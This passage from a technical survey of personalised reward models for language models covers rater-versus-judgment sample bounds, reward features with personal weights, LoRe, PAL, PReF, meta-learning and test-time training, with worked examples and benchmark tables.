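| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 74.1% | 74.5% |

The predictions in the first column are about as good as guessing, and slightly worse for the two travel datasets. Using other people's choices improved predictions on every dataset, while adding facts such as age and income made a large difference only for London trips and beer. Arcanjo and colleagues also had a language model estimate each person's trade-offs. A hierarchical model fitted to about six people matched the accuracy of these estimates on every dataset except beer, where it needed about 65. These choices involve a short list of known attributes, such as price and travel time.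 A reward model must first learn which qualities of an answer matter, so it will probably need data from more people.

### More people or more judgments from each

Barreto and colleagues analyse how the number of people and the number of judgments from each affect what a dataset can show about the whole population. Suppose $m$ people each supply $n$ judgments. For a fixed predictor $c$, let $L_S(c)$ be its average loss on these judgments and $L_{\mathcal D}(c)$ its expected loss over the whole population. Their Proposition 1 limits how far apart these two losses can be. The chance that they differ by more than the following bound is at most $\delta$:

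$$\frac{g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\,(W/n+B)}}{3m}$$

where $g=\ln(2/\delta)$, so a smaller allowed probability of failure $\delta$ gives a larger bound. The term $W$ is the within-person variance, meaning how much the loss varies from one judgment to another by the same person, averaged over people. More judgments per person reduce its effect, which is why the formula divides it by $n$. The term $B$ is the between-person variance, meaning how much the average loss differs from person to person. Only more people can reduce its effect.

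The table uses a failure probability of 0.05, a within-person variance of 0.04 and a between-person variance of 0.02. The first three rows divide the same 1,000 judgments in different ways.

| People | Judgments from each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.022 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.053 |

With 100 people, collecting unlimited judgments from each barely lowers the bound compared with collecting ten. For a fixed total number of judgments, the bound is lowest when each judgment comes from a different person.

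The proof caps the loss and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, so the bounds look smaller than they would in the original units. If the cap is a loss of 10, a bound of 0.056 allows an error of 0.56 before rescaling, while guessing has a loss of only 0.69. The proposition also covers only a predictor chosen before seeing the data. Proposition 2 covers a trained model by doubling the bound and replacing $g$ with $\ln(2|\mathcal C_\alpha|/\delta)$, where $|\mathcal C_\alpha|$ is the number of predictors needed to approximate every model that training could produce. With a million such predictors, far fewer than a neural network would need, the bound of 0.022 for 1,000 people becomes about 0.10, plus a term for the approximation.

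Collecting one judgment per person is the best way to estimate a predictor's loss across the population, but a poor way to learn how people differ. In the 51-to-49 case, asking each person twice would distinguish between the two explanations, because people with firm views would always repeat their choice, while people who were nearly indifferent would repeat it only half the time. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each judgment with another by the same person is enough for an approximate correction towards average reward.

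Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats it takes to rank options by average utility. If $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options, the number of repeats a simple method needs grows at least as fast as $1/\Delta^2$. Better methods need only about $\log(1/\Delta)$, and no method can manage with fewer in the worst case. Halving the gap at least quadruples the repeats for the simple method but adds a fixed number for the better ones. One of their methods uses a constant number of repeats on average, whatever the gap.

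Large datasets often contain few judgments per person. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. Their analysis also assumes that repeated answers are independent, which is false if people remember what they chose and stick to it.

### When new users differ from the raters

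Most importantly, the bound assumes that the raters are independent draws from the same population as future users. If developers recruit 1,000 people from one country, the bound applies to other people who might have been recruited in the same way, but it does not apply to users elsewhere. Groups can differ even when they work on the same task. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found large disagreements between crowdworkers and screened experts over individual comparisons.

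Hierarchical models depend on the same assumption, because they start everyone's estimate at the group average. In the example with one weight, the hierarchical estimate after eight judgments has an average squared error of 0.33, against 0.50 for an estimate based on the person's judgments alone. But for anyone more than about 1.6 standard deviations from the group average, using only the person's judgments would give a lower average error. In a bell-shaped population, that is about one person in nine.

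Starting from the raters' average could make estimates worse for nearly everyone in a community that the raters did not represent. If the raters' average weight were 1 and the community's were −2, the model's estimate for a typical member would start at 1 and reach only −1 after eight judgments. The expected squared error would be 1.22, more than twice what it would be if the model ignored the raters' average.

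## Shared reward features with personal weights

Reward-feature models learn from many raters' judgments which features of a chatbot's answer matter, and they describe each person by the weight they give to each feature. In the self-driving-car dilemmas, researchers could list the features themselves, such as how many children a decision saves, but nobody has such a list for a chatbot's answers. The estimate for a new person doesn't have to start at the raters' average, but it can only use features learned from those raters' judgments.

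### From many raters to one new user

Barreto and colleagues give person $h$ the reward

$$r_h(x,y)=\langle \phi(x,y),\,w_h\rangle$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ reward features, the same for everyone, and $w_h$ is the person's own list of $d$ weights. A pooled reward model is the special case in which everyone has the same weights.

The only extra information training needs is an anonymous label showing which rater judged each pair. The developers replace the language model's final layer with $d$ outputs, one per feature, and give each rater a separate set of weights. Training adjusts the features and weights together to make each rater's choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. Raters don't have to explain what they value, and a learned feature may not correspond to any word they would use.

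For a new user, the developers freeze the features and fit only the weights to a few of that user's judgments. This is logistic regression on feature differences, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

Suppose the model has learned two features that track the number of examples and the number of technical terms in an answer. A new user makes three choices:

| Choice | Examples (chosen minus rejected) | Technical terms (chosen minus rejected) |
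|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 |

In the third choice, the user gave up an example to avoid two technical terms. Weights of 1 and −1 order all three pairs correctly, but weights of 10 and −10 make the same choices even more probable, so plain logistic regression would let the weights grow without limit. A penalty on large weights prevents this. The fit then minimises

$$-\sum_i \ln\sigma\big(\langle w,\Delta\phi_i\rangle\big)+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

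where $\Delta\phi_i$ is a row of the table. With $\beta=0.5$, the best weights are about 0.47 for examples and −1.10 for technical terms.

In a fourth pair, answer A has two more examples and two more technical terms than answer B. The reward gap is $2\times0.47-2\times1.10=-1.26$, so the model predicts a 22% chance that this user will choose A. Three choices are weak evidence for this prediction, since weights of 1.5 and −1 also order all three pairs correctly but predict a 73% chance. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which means indifference, whereas a hierarchical model pulls them towards the group average.

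### Simulated users with 13 likes and dislikes

To test the method against known preferences, Barreto and colleagues wrote formulas for 13 features of an answer. Some are superficial, such as length or the share of characters that are vowels. Others depend on grammar or meaning, such as the share of adjectives or of synonyms for words in the prompt. Each simulated user either likes or dislikes each feature, which allows 8,192 users. A user always chooses the answer with the higher total, so a perfect model would score 100%.

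In the main comparison, 60 raters judged about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and each rater had a 70% chance of liking each feature. The reward-feature model, built on Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B, was not given the formulas and learned 32 features of its own. The researchers then adapted it to 500 users who had not been raters.

| Judgments from each new user | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
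| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five judgments or fewer, personalised predictions were worse than those of a pooled model, which scored 62.6%. The adaptation step doesn't use the raters' average weights, so it has to estimate each person's weights from those few judgments alone. Starting from the average would avoid this loss. Meta Reward Modeling, a 2026 method, instead trains the starting point.

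Barreto and colleagues also tried keeping the pooled model's internal representation and fitting only a new last layer to each user's ten judgments. This scored 62.9%, almost the same as no adaptation. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters don't capture how people differ. The set-up makes this plausible. Since 70% of raters like each feature and 30% dislike it, the average weight on every feature is 0.4, so a pooled model needs only the sum of the 13 features and doesn't have to represent each one separately.

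However, the comparison changed both the features and the number of weights, so some of the failure may come from the number of weights. The new last layer had to fit 1,024 weights to ten judgments, one for each number in the pooled representation, while the reward-feature model had to fit 32. A variant that trained a small neural network to produce its features while fitting the new users' weights also had far more to fit. It scored 52% to 55% with ten judgments and 56% to 57% with 100.

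Two general language models from 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o, did no better than chance when the researchers put ten of a user's choices in the prompt. Part of the reason is that chatbot training rarely involves preferences about vowels. For a simulated user who valued only helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4, Gemini reached 63.4% accuracy without examples and 62.0% with ten, while GPT-4o reached 63.9% with ten. Both models seem to have used their default standard for a good answer, regardless of the user's choices. They are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can infer from examples.

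The learned features also generalised to new answers. When the adapted and pooled models each picked the best of up to 40 answers from other language models, the simulated users preferred the adapted model's pick more often, and this difference grew with the number of candidates.

### Narrowing the set of possible people

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same design but requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so each person's reward is a blend of a few basis rewards. This rules out the negative weight on technical terms in the worked example, so the model would need a separate basis reward for plain language. The constraint narrows the range of weights to be estimated from a handful of judgments, but it also prevents a person's reward gap on any pair from exceeding the largest gap that a single basis reward gives.

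LoRe may also help explain why re-fitting the pooled model failed. Bose and colleagues froze the 4,096-number representation of an existing pooled reward model and used judgments from many identified users to learn a linear map from it to a few basis rewards. They then had to fit only one weight per basis reward for each new user, and adaptation worked well. A pooled representation can therefore hold much of the information needed to adapt to a new user, provided that other people's data is first used to reduce it to a few dimensions. The test was easier in one respect, because other reward models defined the simulated users' tastes, which are probably closer than a taste for alliteration to what a pooled reward model represents.

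Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start from a different picture, the ideal point model that the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Answers and people are points in the same space, and a person prefers the answer closer to their own point. This suits tastes with a middle, such as wanting an answer of about 300 words rather than 100 or 500. In one version of PAL, the reward is in effect the negative squared distance between the answer's point $f(y)$ and the person's point $a$:

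$$-\lVert f(y)-a\rVert^2=2\langle f(y),a\rangle-\lVert f(y)\rVert^2-\lVert a\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in comparisons. The remaining terms form a reward-feature model with personal weights $2a$ and one extra feature, $\lVert f(y)\rVert^2$, whose weight is the same for everyone.

PAL's main restriction is that each person's point is a weighted average of a few prototypes, and a new user's judgments determine only the weights. If the space measured only length and the prototypes were at 100 and 500 words, the model could represent anyone who wants a length in between, but not someone who wants 800 words. Before a new user gives any judgments, PAL uses the average of all seen users as its first guess.

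### Choosing what to ask

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) present a method called PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They leave the weights free, as Barreto and colleagues do, and concentrate on how to learn the model and question new users. Learning features and weights together is unstable, partly because doubling every feature and halving every weight changes no prediction. PReF therefore initialises training with singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that best reproduce a table with a row for each rater and a column for each preference pair. Without this initialisation, results varied much more between training runs.

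The technique needs several people to judge the same pairs. If only one person judges a pair and chooses the shorter answer, they may like brevity, or the shorter answer may have been better. When several people judge the pair and split, their disagreement shows that their tastes differ. Most public datasets have little overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play the users and supply the missing judgments. Some methods work without heavy overlap, because shared features also link different pairs. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, only about three raters judged each pair.

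For a new user, PReF asks about the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain, which it measures as

$$\sqrt{\Delta\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\Delta\phi},\qquad H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\Delta\phi_i^{\top}+\beta I$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the choice the user made in pair $i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $H$ is large in directions that earlier questions have tested well. After the three choices in the worked example, the most uncertain direction is about $(0.88,-0.48)$. The next question should therefore compare an answer that has more examples and somewhat fewer technical terms with one that has fewer examples and somewhat more technical terms. PReF then has a language model write two answers that differ in this way.

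With 15 questions chosen this way, PReF matched the accuracy it reached with more than 40 random ones. Using more than six base features helped little when each user supplied 40 judgments, though the language models that simulated the users may have had simpler preferences than people do. The selection rule depends only on how uncertain the reward gap is, so it can pick a question whose answer is already fairly predictable, as in the example, where the model gives one side a 72% chance.

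### Personal changes inside the network

All these methods apply personal weights at the end of the network or to a person's position in its output space. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, personalise the layers underneath. They change a weight matrix of the language model by

$$\Delta\Theta_i=B\,W_i$$

where everyone shares the narrow matrix $B$, and person $i$ has their own matrix $W_i$. The shared matrix fixes a few directions in which the network may change, and the personal one determines how it changes along them. Two people can then differ in what the network extracts from an answer, as well as in how much they value it.

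This flexibility requires many more parameters per person. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a $B$ of width 8, each person has 32,768 parameters, compared with 32 weights in Barreto and colleagues' model. The method's guarantees apply to people who supplied training data, and include an error that depends on how diverse those people's preferences are. On summaries judged by real annotators, the method beat the best earlier one by 1.4 percentage points.

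### Keeping track of uncertainty about the person

The worked example gave one pair of weights, although very different weights fitted the choices too. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent a person by a normal distribution over a space of preferences instead of a single point. A network turns each judgment into an estimate $\mu_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and the method combines them by precision:

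$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

An estimate of 1 (standard deviation 1) and an estimate of 3 (standard deviation 2) combine into an estimate of 1.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. The person's weight on each basis reward depends on how close their distribution is to the one the model has learned for that basis. The weights for a new user therefore don't need to be fitted, and computing them takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit them.

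The method also makes predictions less confident when the basis rewards disagree. If a person weights two basis rewards equally, and one scores the first answer 3 points higher than the second while the other scores it 1 point lower, the average gap is 1. An ordinary model would predict a 73% chance that the person chooses the first answer, but the correction for disagreement lowers this to 65%. With this correction, the calibration error on one of the simulated benchmarks was 1.0 points, compared with 1.6 for a pooled model.

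The method makes the same cautious predictions for someone who values two things equally as for someone whose tastes are unclear, so what it treats as uncertainty isn't always doubt about the person. In the formula for $\sigma^2$, conflicting judgments also reduce the uncertainty as much as consistent ones do, unless the network individually marks each conflicting judgment as unreliable.

The advantage of any of these methods also depends on the underlying network. The table shows accuracy for unseen users in two studies. Both used the PersonalLLM benchmark, in a setting where each simulated user follows one of ten public reward models almost exactly.

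| Method | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 89.3% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 88.6% |
| PReF | not tested | 81.1% |
| Variational reward factorization | not tested | 95.1% |

LoRe beat the pooled model by seven points in its developers' test but lost to it by two in a second study. In the developers' test, every method except the pretrained reference used a frozen representation from a strong reward model, while the second study trained a much smaller language model throughout. PReF scored 94.4% for seen users in the second study, 13 points more than for unseen users. Fitting each user's weights freely may cause this gap when new users supply few judgments.

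### Answers without judgments

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements each user's judgments with answers that nobody has judged. It fits a model with LoRe's design to the available comparisons, then uses that model to label a large pool of unjudged answers separately for each user. Answers that the model confidently labels as chosen or rejected become extra training data. It then retrains the model from scratch on both kinds of data and repeats the cycle.

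Labelling a single answer requires scores that are comparable across prompts, but comparisons determine only the differences between scores on the same prompt. Suppose one prompt's answers score 101 and 100, and another's score 1 and 0. The rejected answer to the first prompt then scores far above the chosen answer to the second. PerSPL therefore penalises pairs whose average score is far from zero, which would shift both pairs to 0.5 and −0.5.

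Adding unjudged answers lowered accuracy for seen users by 2.9 to 6.5 points across four settings without this centring, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. For unseen users, the gain with centring was only 0 to 0.6 points. Small gains are unsurprising because the extra labels are the model's own guesses and contain no new evidence about the person. These labels may mainly smooth out errors. When Xu and colleagues flipped 20% of simulated users' labels at random, adding unjudged answers raised accuracy by 3.2 points, but by only 0.7 points if the answers came from language models absent from the labelled data.

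### People the features can't describe

No choice of weights can express a value that the features don't record. Suppose two answers have the same number of examples and technical terms, but only one is told as a story. If those two counts are the only features, $\Delta\phi$ is zero, so the model predicts 50% for every user. Someone who loves stories could choose the story a thousand times without changing the prediction. This person's reward lies outside the span of the features, which is the set of rewards that some list of weights can produce.

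Agreement among the raters can cause the same problem. Suppose raters differ in how much they like examples but all give a weight of 1 to politeness and a weight of 1 to caution. Every rater's reward then has the form

$$a_h\,(\text{examples})+(\text{politeness}+\text{caution})$$

Two features, one for examples and one for the sum of politeness and caution, are enough to fit all the judgments. No weighting of these features can represent a newcomer who likes politeness but dislikes caution, with weights of 1 and −1. If one answer is a unit more polite and a unit less cautious than another but otherwise the same, the sum is equal for both. The model therefore predicts a 50% chance that the newcomer will choose the first answer, when the true chance is 88%. Training might separate politeness and caution by chance, but fitting the judgments doesn't require it. If the raters agreed only on politeness,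 it could have its own feature, and the model could then represent even someone who disliked it, provided the personal weights were unrestricted.

The form of the weights therefore affects which newcomers a model can describe:

| New person | Free weights | Weighted average of bases or prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| New mixture of known tastes | Yes | Yes |
| Known taste, but reversed or much stronger | Yes | Only if a basis or prototype is extreme enough |
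| Taste that no feature records | No | No |

Most simulated tests cover only the first row. With 60 raters and a 30% chance of disliking each feature, the chance that all of them liked a given feature was below one in a billion. A held-out user almost always had a combination of likes and dislikes that no rater had, but each like and dislike in it also appeared among the raters. By the support definition this is interpolation, since raters and users came from the same distribution. Barreto and colleagues also tested raters and users drawn from different distributions. This hurt the pooled model much more than the personal one, but everyone still cared about the same 13 features.

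The experiment that came closest to testing a new kind of person used public reward models as stand-ins for groups of people. It trained on all but one of these models, then adapted to the one left out using 50 of its judgments. The personal model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. But all the stand-ins had learned from human preference data, so the one left out probably had few preferences that the others lacked.

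*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses two simulated control tasks to test new users whose behaviour was missing from training. After asking a new user 30 questions, its methods predicted choices better than variational preference learning, an earlier approach that compresses a person's judgments into a short code. These tasks involve few goals, so an unseen behaviour may still be a new weighting of familiar ones, but a user from a community with no raters may care about something the features leave out.

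With 32 features, some set of weights can reproduce almost any ten choices, so a good fit to a new person's judgments doesn't show that the features suit them. To test that, developers have to set aside some of the person's judgments and check whether the model predicts these better as the person supplies more of the others. If accuracy levels off well below what the person's own consistency would allow, the features are probably missing something that matters to them.

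## Meta-learning how to adapt to a new person

Meta-learning trains a reward model to adapt to a new person from a few judgments. During training, it adapts the model to each person whose judgments the developers already have, using a few of those judgments. It then tests the adapted model on the person's other judgments and changes the shared model so that the next adaptation works better. Testing predictions on some of a new person's own judgments also shows whether adaptation worked for that person, but only after this training is over. The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues was not trained to adapt in this way, since its training used all of each rater's judgments at once.

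### Each person as a task

Meta-learning usually means training over many tasks, each with its own small dataset. Here, each person is a task. Developers split each person's judgments into a support set, which the model adapts to, and a query set, which tests the adapted model.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed a method that works for any model trained by gradient descent. It learns a starting point $w_0$ from which a few steps on a small support set give good results. The inner update adapts the weights to person $i$:

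$$w_i=w_0-\alpha\,\nabla L_i^{\text{support}}(w_0)$$

The outer update then improves the starting point, using the query losses of the adapted weights:

$$w_0\leftarrow w_0-\beta\,\nabla_{w_0}\sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(w_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The outer gradient measures how the query loss would change if the starting point changed, so computing it requires differentiating through the inner update. This involves second derivatives, so training takes more computation.

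Suppose the reward is $w$ times the number of examples in an answer, $w$ starts at 1 and $\alpha=1$. One person likes examples and another dislikes them. Each person gives one support judgment and one query judgment. Each judgment compares two answers that differ by one example.

| | Likes examples | Dislikes examples |
|---|---|---|
| Query loss before adapting | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Weight after the inner update | 1.27 | 0.27 |
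| Query loss after adapting | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Gradient at the adapted weight | −0.22 | 0.57 |
| Gradient at the starting weight | −0.18 | 0.46 |

Each value in the last row is the value above it multiplied by 0.80, because moving the starting weight by 1 moves the adapted weight by about 0.80. The two gradients add up to 0.28, so with $\beta=0.5$ the starting weight falls from 1 to 0.86. Ordinary training on the same two query judgments would lower it to 0.77. Meta-learning moves it less because adapting to each person's support judgment already makes part of the correction.

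If people are evenly split like this, both kinds of training end at a weight of zero. Meta-learning can still help by adjusting the features. Starting from a weight of zero, after one judgment in favour of examples, the model predicts a 62% chance that the person will choose the answer with one more example next time. If training doubles the scale of the feature, the same judgment produces a reward gap of 2 instead of 0.5, and the prediction rises to 88%. The larger scale lowers the query loss if people choose consistently and raises it if they are erratic. Meta-learning therefore sets how far one judgment should move the estimate, which a hierarchical Bayesian model estimates from the variance between people.

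Early work on meta-learned rewards came from robotics. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) inferred rewards from demonstrations of a task. Many rewards can explain the same few demonstrations, but related tasks have a lot in common. A robot moving through a home, for example, should avoid obstacles and keep its distance from people whatever its errand. The paper trained a reward network on many tasks so that it could learn a new task's reward in a few gradient steps from a handful of demonstrations. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna, 2022) used preferences instead of demonstrations. Using data from other tasks cut the feedback needed to train simulated robot arms by a factor of 20, and the method also worked on a real arm.

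### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply the two updates to people's preferences in a method called Meta Reward Modeling. As in LoRe, each person's reward is a weighted combination of shared base reward functions. The inner update takes one gradient step on the person's weights, using 10% of their training judgments as the support set. The outer update uses the other 90% to improve the starting weights and the base reward functions. Adapting to a new person then takes only one or a few gradient steps, and the system stores only the weights for that person.

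Averaging the query losses would favour people with common tastes, so the outer update gives more weight to people the model still predicts badly after adapting. If $L_i$ is person $i$'s query loss, it minimises

$$\sum_i \sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i-\tau}{\gamma}\right)L_i$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that separates the harder half of the people in a training batch from the easier half, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weighting changes there. With $\tau=0.7$ and $\gamma=0.5$, a loss of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.35 and a loss of 1.0 gets a weight of 0.65. The weighting has to be mild. When Cai and colleagues concentrated on the hardest tenth instead of the hardest half, average accuracy fell, and so did accuracy for the hardest people.

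The researchers tested the method on 1,287 people from PRISM, with about six conversations each. Half of the people supplied the training data, and the model then adapted to the other half. The table shows how removing one part of the method at a time changed accuracy for unseen users.

| Version | All unseen users | Worst-predicted 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| No meta-learning | 63.1% | 36.1% |
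| No extra weight on hard-to-learn people | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| One network instead of base functions | 63.8% | 37.2% |

Removing meta-learning lowered the score the most, by 1.8 points. That version trained each person's weights independently and did worse than a pooled model, which scored 64.2%. On this dataset, then, personalisation beat the pooled model only with meta-learning, and by less than one point.

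The objective meant to help hard-to-learn people raised the score of the worst-predicted tenth by only 0.7 points. Each person had only about three test conversations, so some would land in that tenth by bad luck alone. That group's score of 37.9% is therefore not good evidence that the model had their preferences backwards.

Accuracy improved slightly with a second base function and hardly at all with more than two. With two base functions, the ranking of answers depends only on the relative size of the two weights, so people can differ along just one dimension. Either the important differences between the people in PRISM are that simple, or a few conversations provide too little data to detect other differences.

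### Adapting without gradient steps

A network can also learn to infer a person's preferences directly from their choices. In Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, an encoder network turns a person's choices into a probability distribution $q$ over a latent vector $z$, a short list of numbers that describes the person. A second network computes the reward from the answer and $z$. Training maximises

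$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\big[\ln P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x,z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\text{choices})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards good predictions of the person's other choices. The second penalises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's distribution and a prior $p(z)$ shared by everyone. Suppose $z$ is a single number and the prior is a standard normal distribution. If the person's distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 2.3 when its mean is 2 and 8.3 when its mean is 4. An unusual position therefore has to improve the predictions much more to outweigh the penalty.

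Poddar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated users, one preferring helpful answers and the other honest ones, and kept only pairs of answers on which the two disagreed. With GPT-2 as the language model, the method's accuracy was 74.8%, against 49.8% for a pooled model. With four simulated users, it was 61.5%, against 53.5%. The method was still more accurate than the pooled model when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels on the past choices. The same simulated users appeared in training and testing, so the encoder only had to identify which of them had made the choices.

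*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on the survey answers of many groups. The network receives representations of some questions and answers, along with a group's preference for each, and predicts the group's preferences for other answers. Each training step picks a group at random and splits its answers into context and targets, which play the same roles as the support and query sets. A new group's answers become the context, so the network adapts without a latent vector or any change to its weights. It gets no information about the order of a group's past answers, because that order should not affect the prediction.

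*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts a person's past choices in the language model's prompt and trains the model as an implicit reward model conditioned on those choices, using a method related to DPO. In one version, the model writes a description of the person before using it to answer. $N$ binary choices can distinguish at most $2^N$ people, so eight choices can distinguish at most 256.

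Singh and colleagues had language models invent 1,500 people and generate their preferences. A language model playing these people preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 82.6% of the time. This rose to 90.3% with written descriptions, close to the 90.9% that the original model achieved when given the person's true description. Answers from a model given ordinary preference training on the same data were preferred 72.4% of the time, so much of the improvement did not come from personalisation.

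On PRISM, Singh and colleagues report 82.8% accuracy for FSPO and 61.7% for a pooled method. Cai and colleagues reached far less than FSPO, 65.2% for unseen users, with a newer underlying reward model. It is hard to say how much of the difference between FSPO and Cai and colleagues' result comes from the method until somebody tests both methods on the same split.

### When the labels make no difference

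A reward model given a person's past choices in its prompt may not infer the person's preferences from them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in simulated users' past choices while leaving the text unchanged. They kept only swaps after which every simulated user who fitted the altered choices would prefer the other answer in the test pair, so a model that had inferred the preference should have switched its prediction every time. Reward models trained to use choices in the prompt switched only 14% of the predictions they had originally got right.

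The models made some use of the past choices. On the dataset with two simulated users, adding the choices raised one model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new pairs was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts such as which questions appeared in the history. Telling the model to attend to the labels raised the switching rate from 7% to 9% on this dataset but lowered it from 21% to 8% on another.

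Their alternative, a form of test-time training, changes some of the network's weights for each person. For each past choice, it adds

$$\Delta W=\eta\,v\,(k^+-k^-)^{\top}$$

to a weight matrix. Here $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the network's internal activations at the end of the chosen and rejected answers, and $v$ is a direction derived from the weights $u$ that produce the reward. In a simplified network with one such layer, the reward of a new answer with activation $k$ changes by

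$$\Delta r=\eta\,\langle u,v\rangle\sum_i\big\langle k_i^+-k_i^-,\,k\big\rangle$$

When $\langle u,v\rangle$ is positive, this update has the same form as Razin and colleagues' formula, with the person's own choices as the training pairs. The inner update needs no backpropagation, so it is simpler and faster than fine-tuning for each person. The method is still meta-learning, because training adjusts the rest of the network so that these updates lead to good predictions of the person's other choices.

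With test-time training, reversing every label switched 78% of predictions. The formula partly guarantees this, since the reversal also flips the sign of $\Delta r$, so accuracy on new pairs is a better test. The table gives results for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, using four past choices per person. The users in the last column are combinations of public reward models.

| Method | Two users | Four users | 120 users |
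|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

The two methods that change weights for each person did best on two of the three datasets, and test-time training did best on all three. When Wang and colleagues replaced test-time training's preference-based update with one designed for predicting text, accuracy with two users fell to 50.1%, so changing weights is not enough and the update must also use the preference.

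Variational preference learning scored 50.2% on the two-user data, far below the 74.8% that its developers, Poddar and colleagues, reported on data of the same design. The two studies used different language models and different amounts of data. The developers also found that, on larger datasets, the encoder needed to train on each pair several times with different sets of past choices, so the method may be sensitive to such details. The low score does not show that encoders in general ignore labels. In the developers' test, flipping half the labels removed all of the method's advantage over a pooled model, so the labels must have had an effect.

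These results come from simulated users and from models with at most one billion parameters. Larger models may connect labels with answers more reliably. The label swap test takes little effort, and developers could run it on any model that personalises from past choices.

### A prior over people

All these methods learn a prior over people, which is an estimate of what someone is likely to want, made before seeing any of their choices. Variational preference learning has an explicit prior over $z$. In model-agnostic meta-learning, the prior is in the starting weights, as *Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning* (2019) notes. Xu and colleagues describe their version as limiting the possible rewards to those within a few gradient steps of the starting weights.

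For a network that takes past choices as context, the prior comes from the people in the training data. If the network minimises the average log loss over those people, and has enough data and flexibility, its best prediction is

$$P(\text{choice}\mid\text{context})=\int P(\text{choice}\mid w)\,p(w\mid\text{context})\,dw$$

where $w$ stands for a person's preferences. This is the Bayesian prediction for someone drawn at random from the training population. FSPO uses a different loss, so the formula describes it only loosely.

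Such a prior makes adaptation fast for familiar kinds of people. Suppose half the people in training like brief, informal answers and the other half like detailed, formal ones. Each preference is worth a reward gap of 2, so people follow it 88% of the time. A new user picks the brief answer in three pairs that differ only in length, which raises the probability that they belong to the brief, informal group from 50% to 99.8%. The model then predicts an 88% chance that they will choose an informal answer over a formal one, although they have made no choices about tone.

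If the new user likes brief, formal answers, the true chance is 12%. More choices about length would not correct the mistake. Three choices of a formal answer over an informal one would cancel the evidence from length and return the model to even odds between the two groups. It would then predict 50% for both length and tone, even though the user had been perfectly consistent. The mistake comes from the prior, which gives no probability to this combination of tastes even though the model can represent length and tone separately.

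A real network may not follow this calculation for someone unlike anyone in training, because its output for that person is an extrapolation. Methods that adapt by gradient descent can keep adjusting to such a person, since further steps on more judgments can move the weights away from the starting point. In Meta Reward Modeling, though, those steps can still produce only combinations of the base reward functions.

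Some design choices make overconfidence more likely. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes an implementation of variational preference learning that sets the spread of $z$ to zero during evaluation and uses only its mean, so uncertainty about the person no longer pulls predictions towards 50%. Singh and colleagues regenerated their synthetic data when the invented people disagreed too much, because some overlap helps a model transfer what it learns from one person to another. Regenerating the data could also make the prior narrower than the real population.

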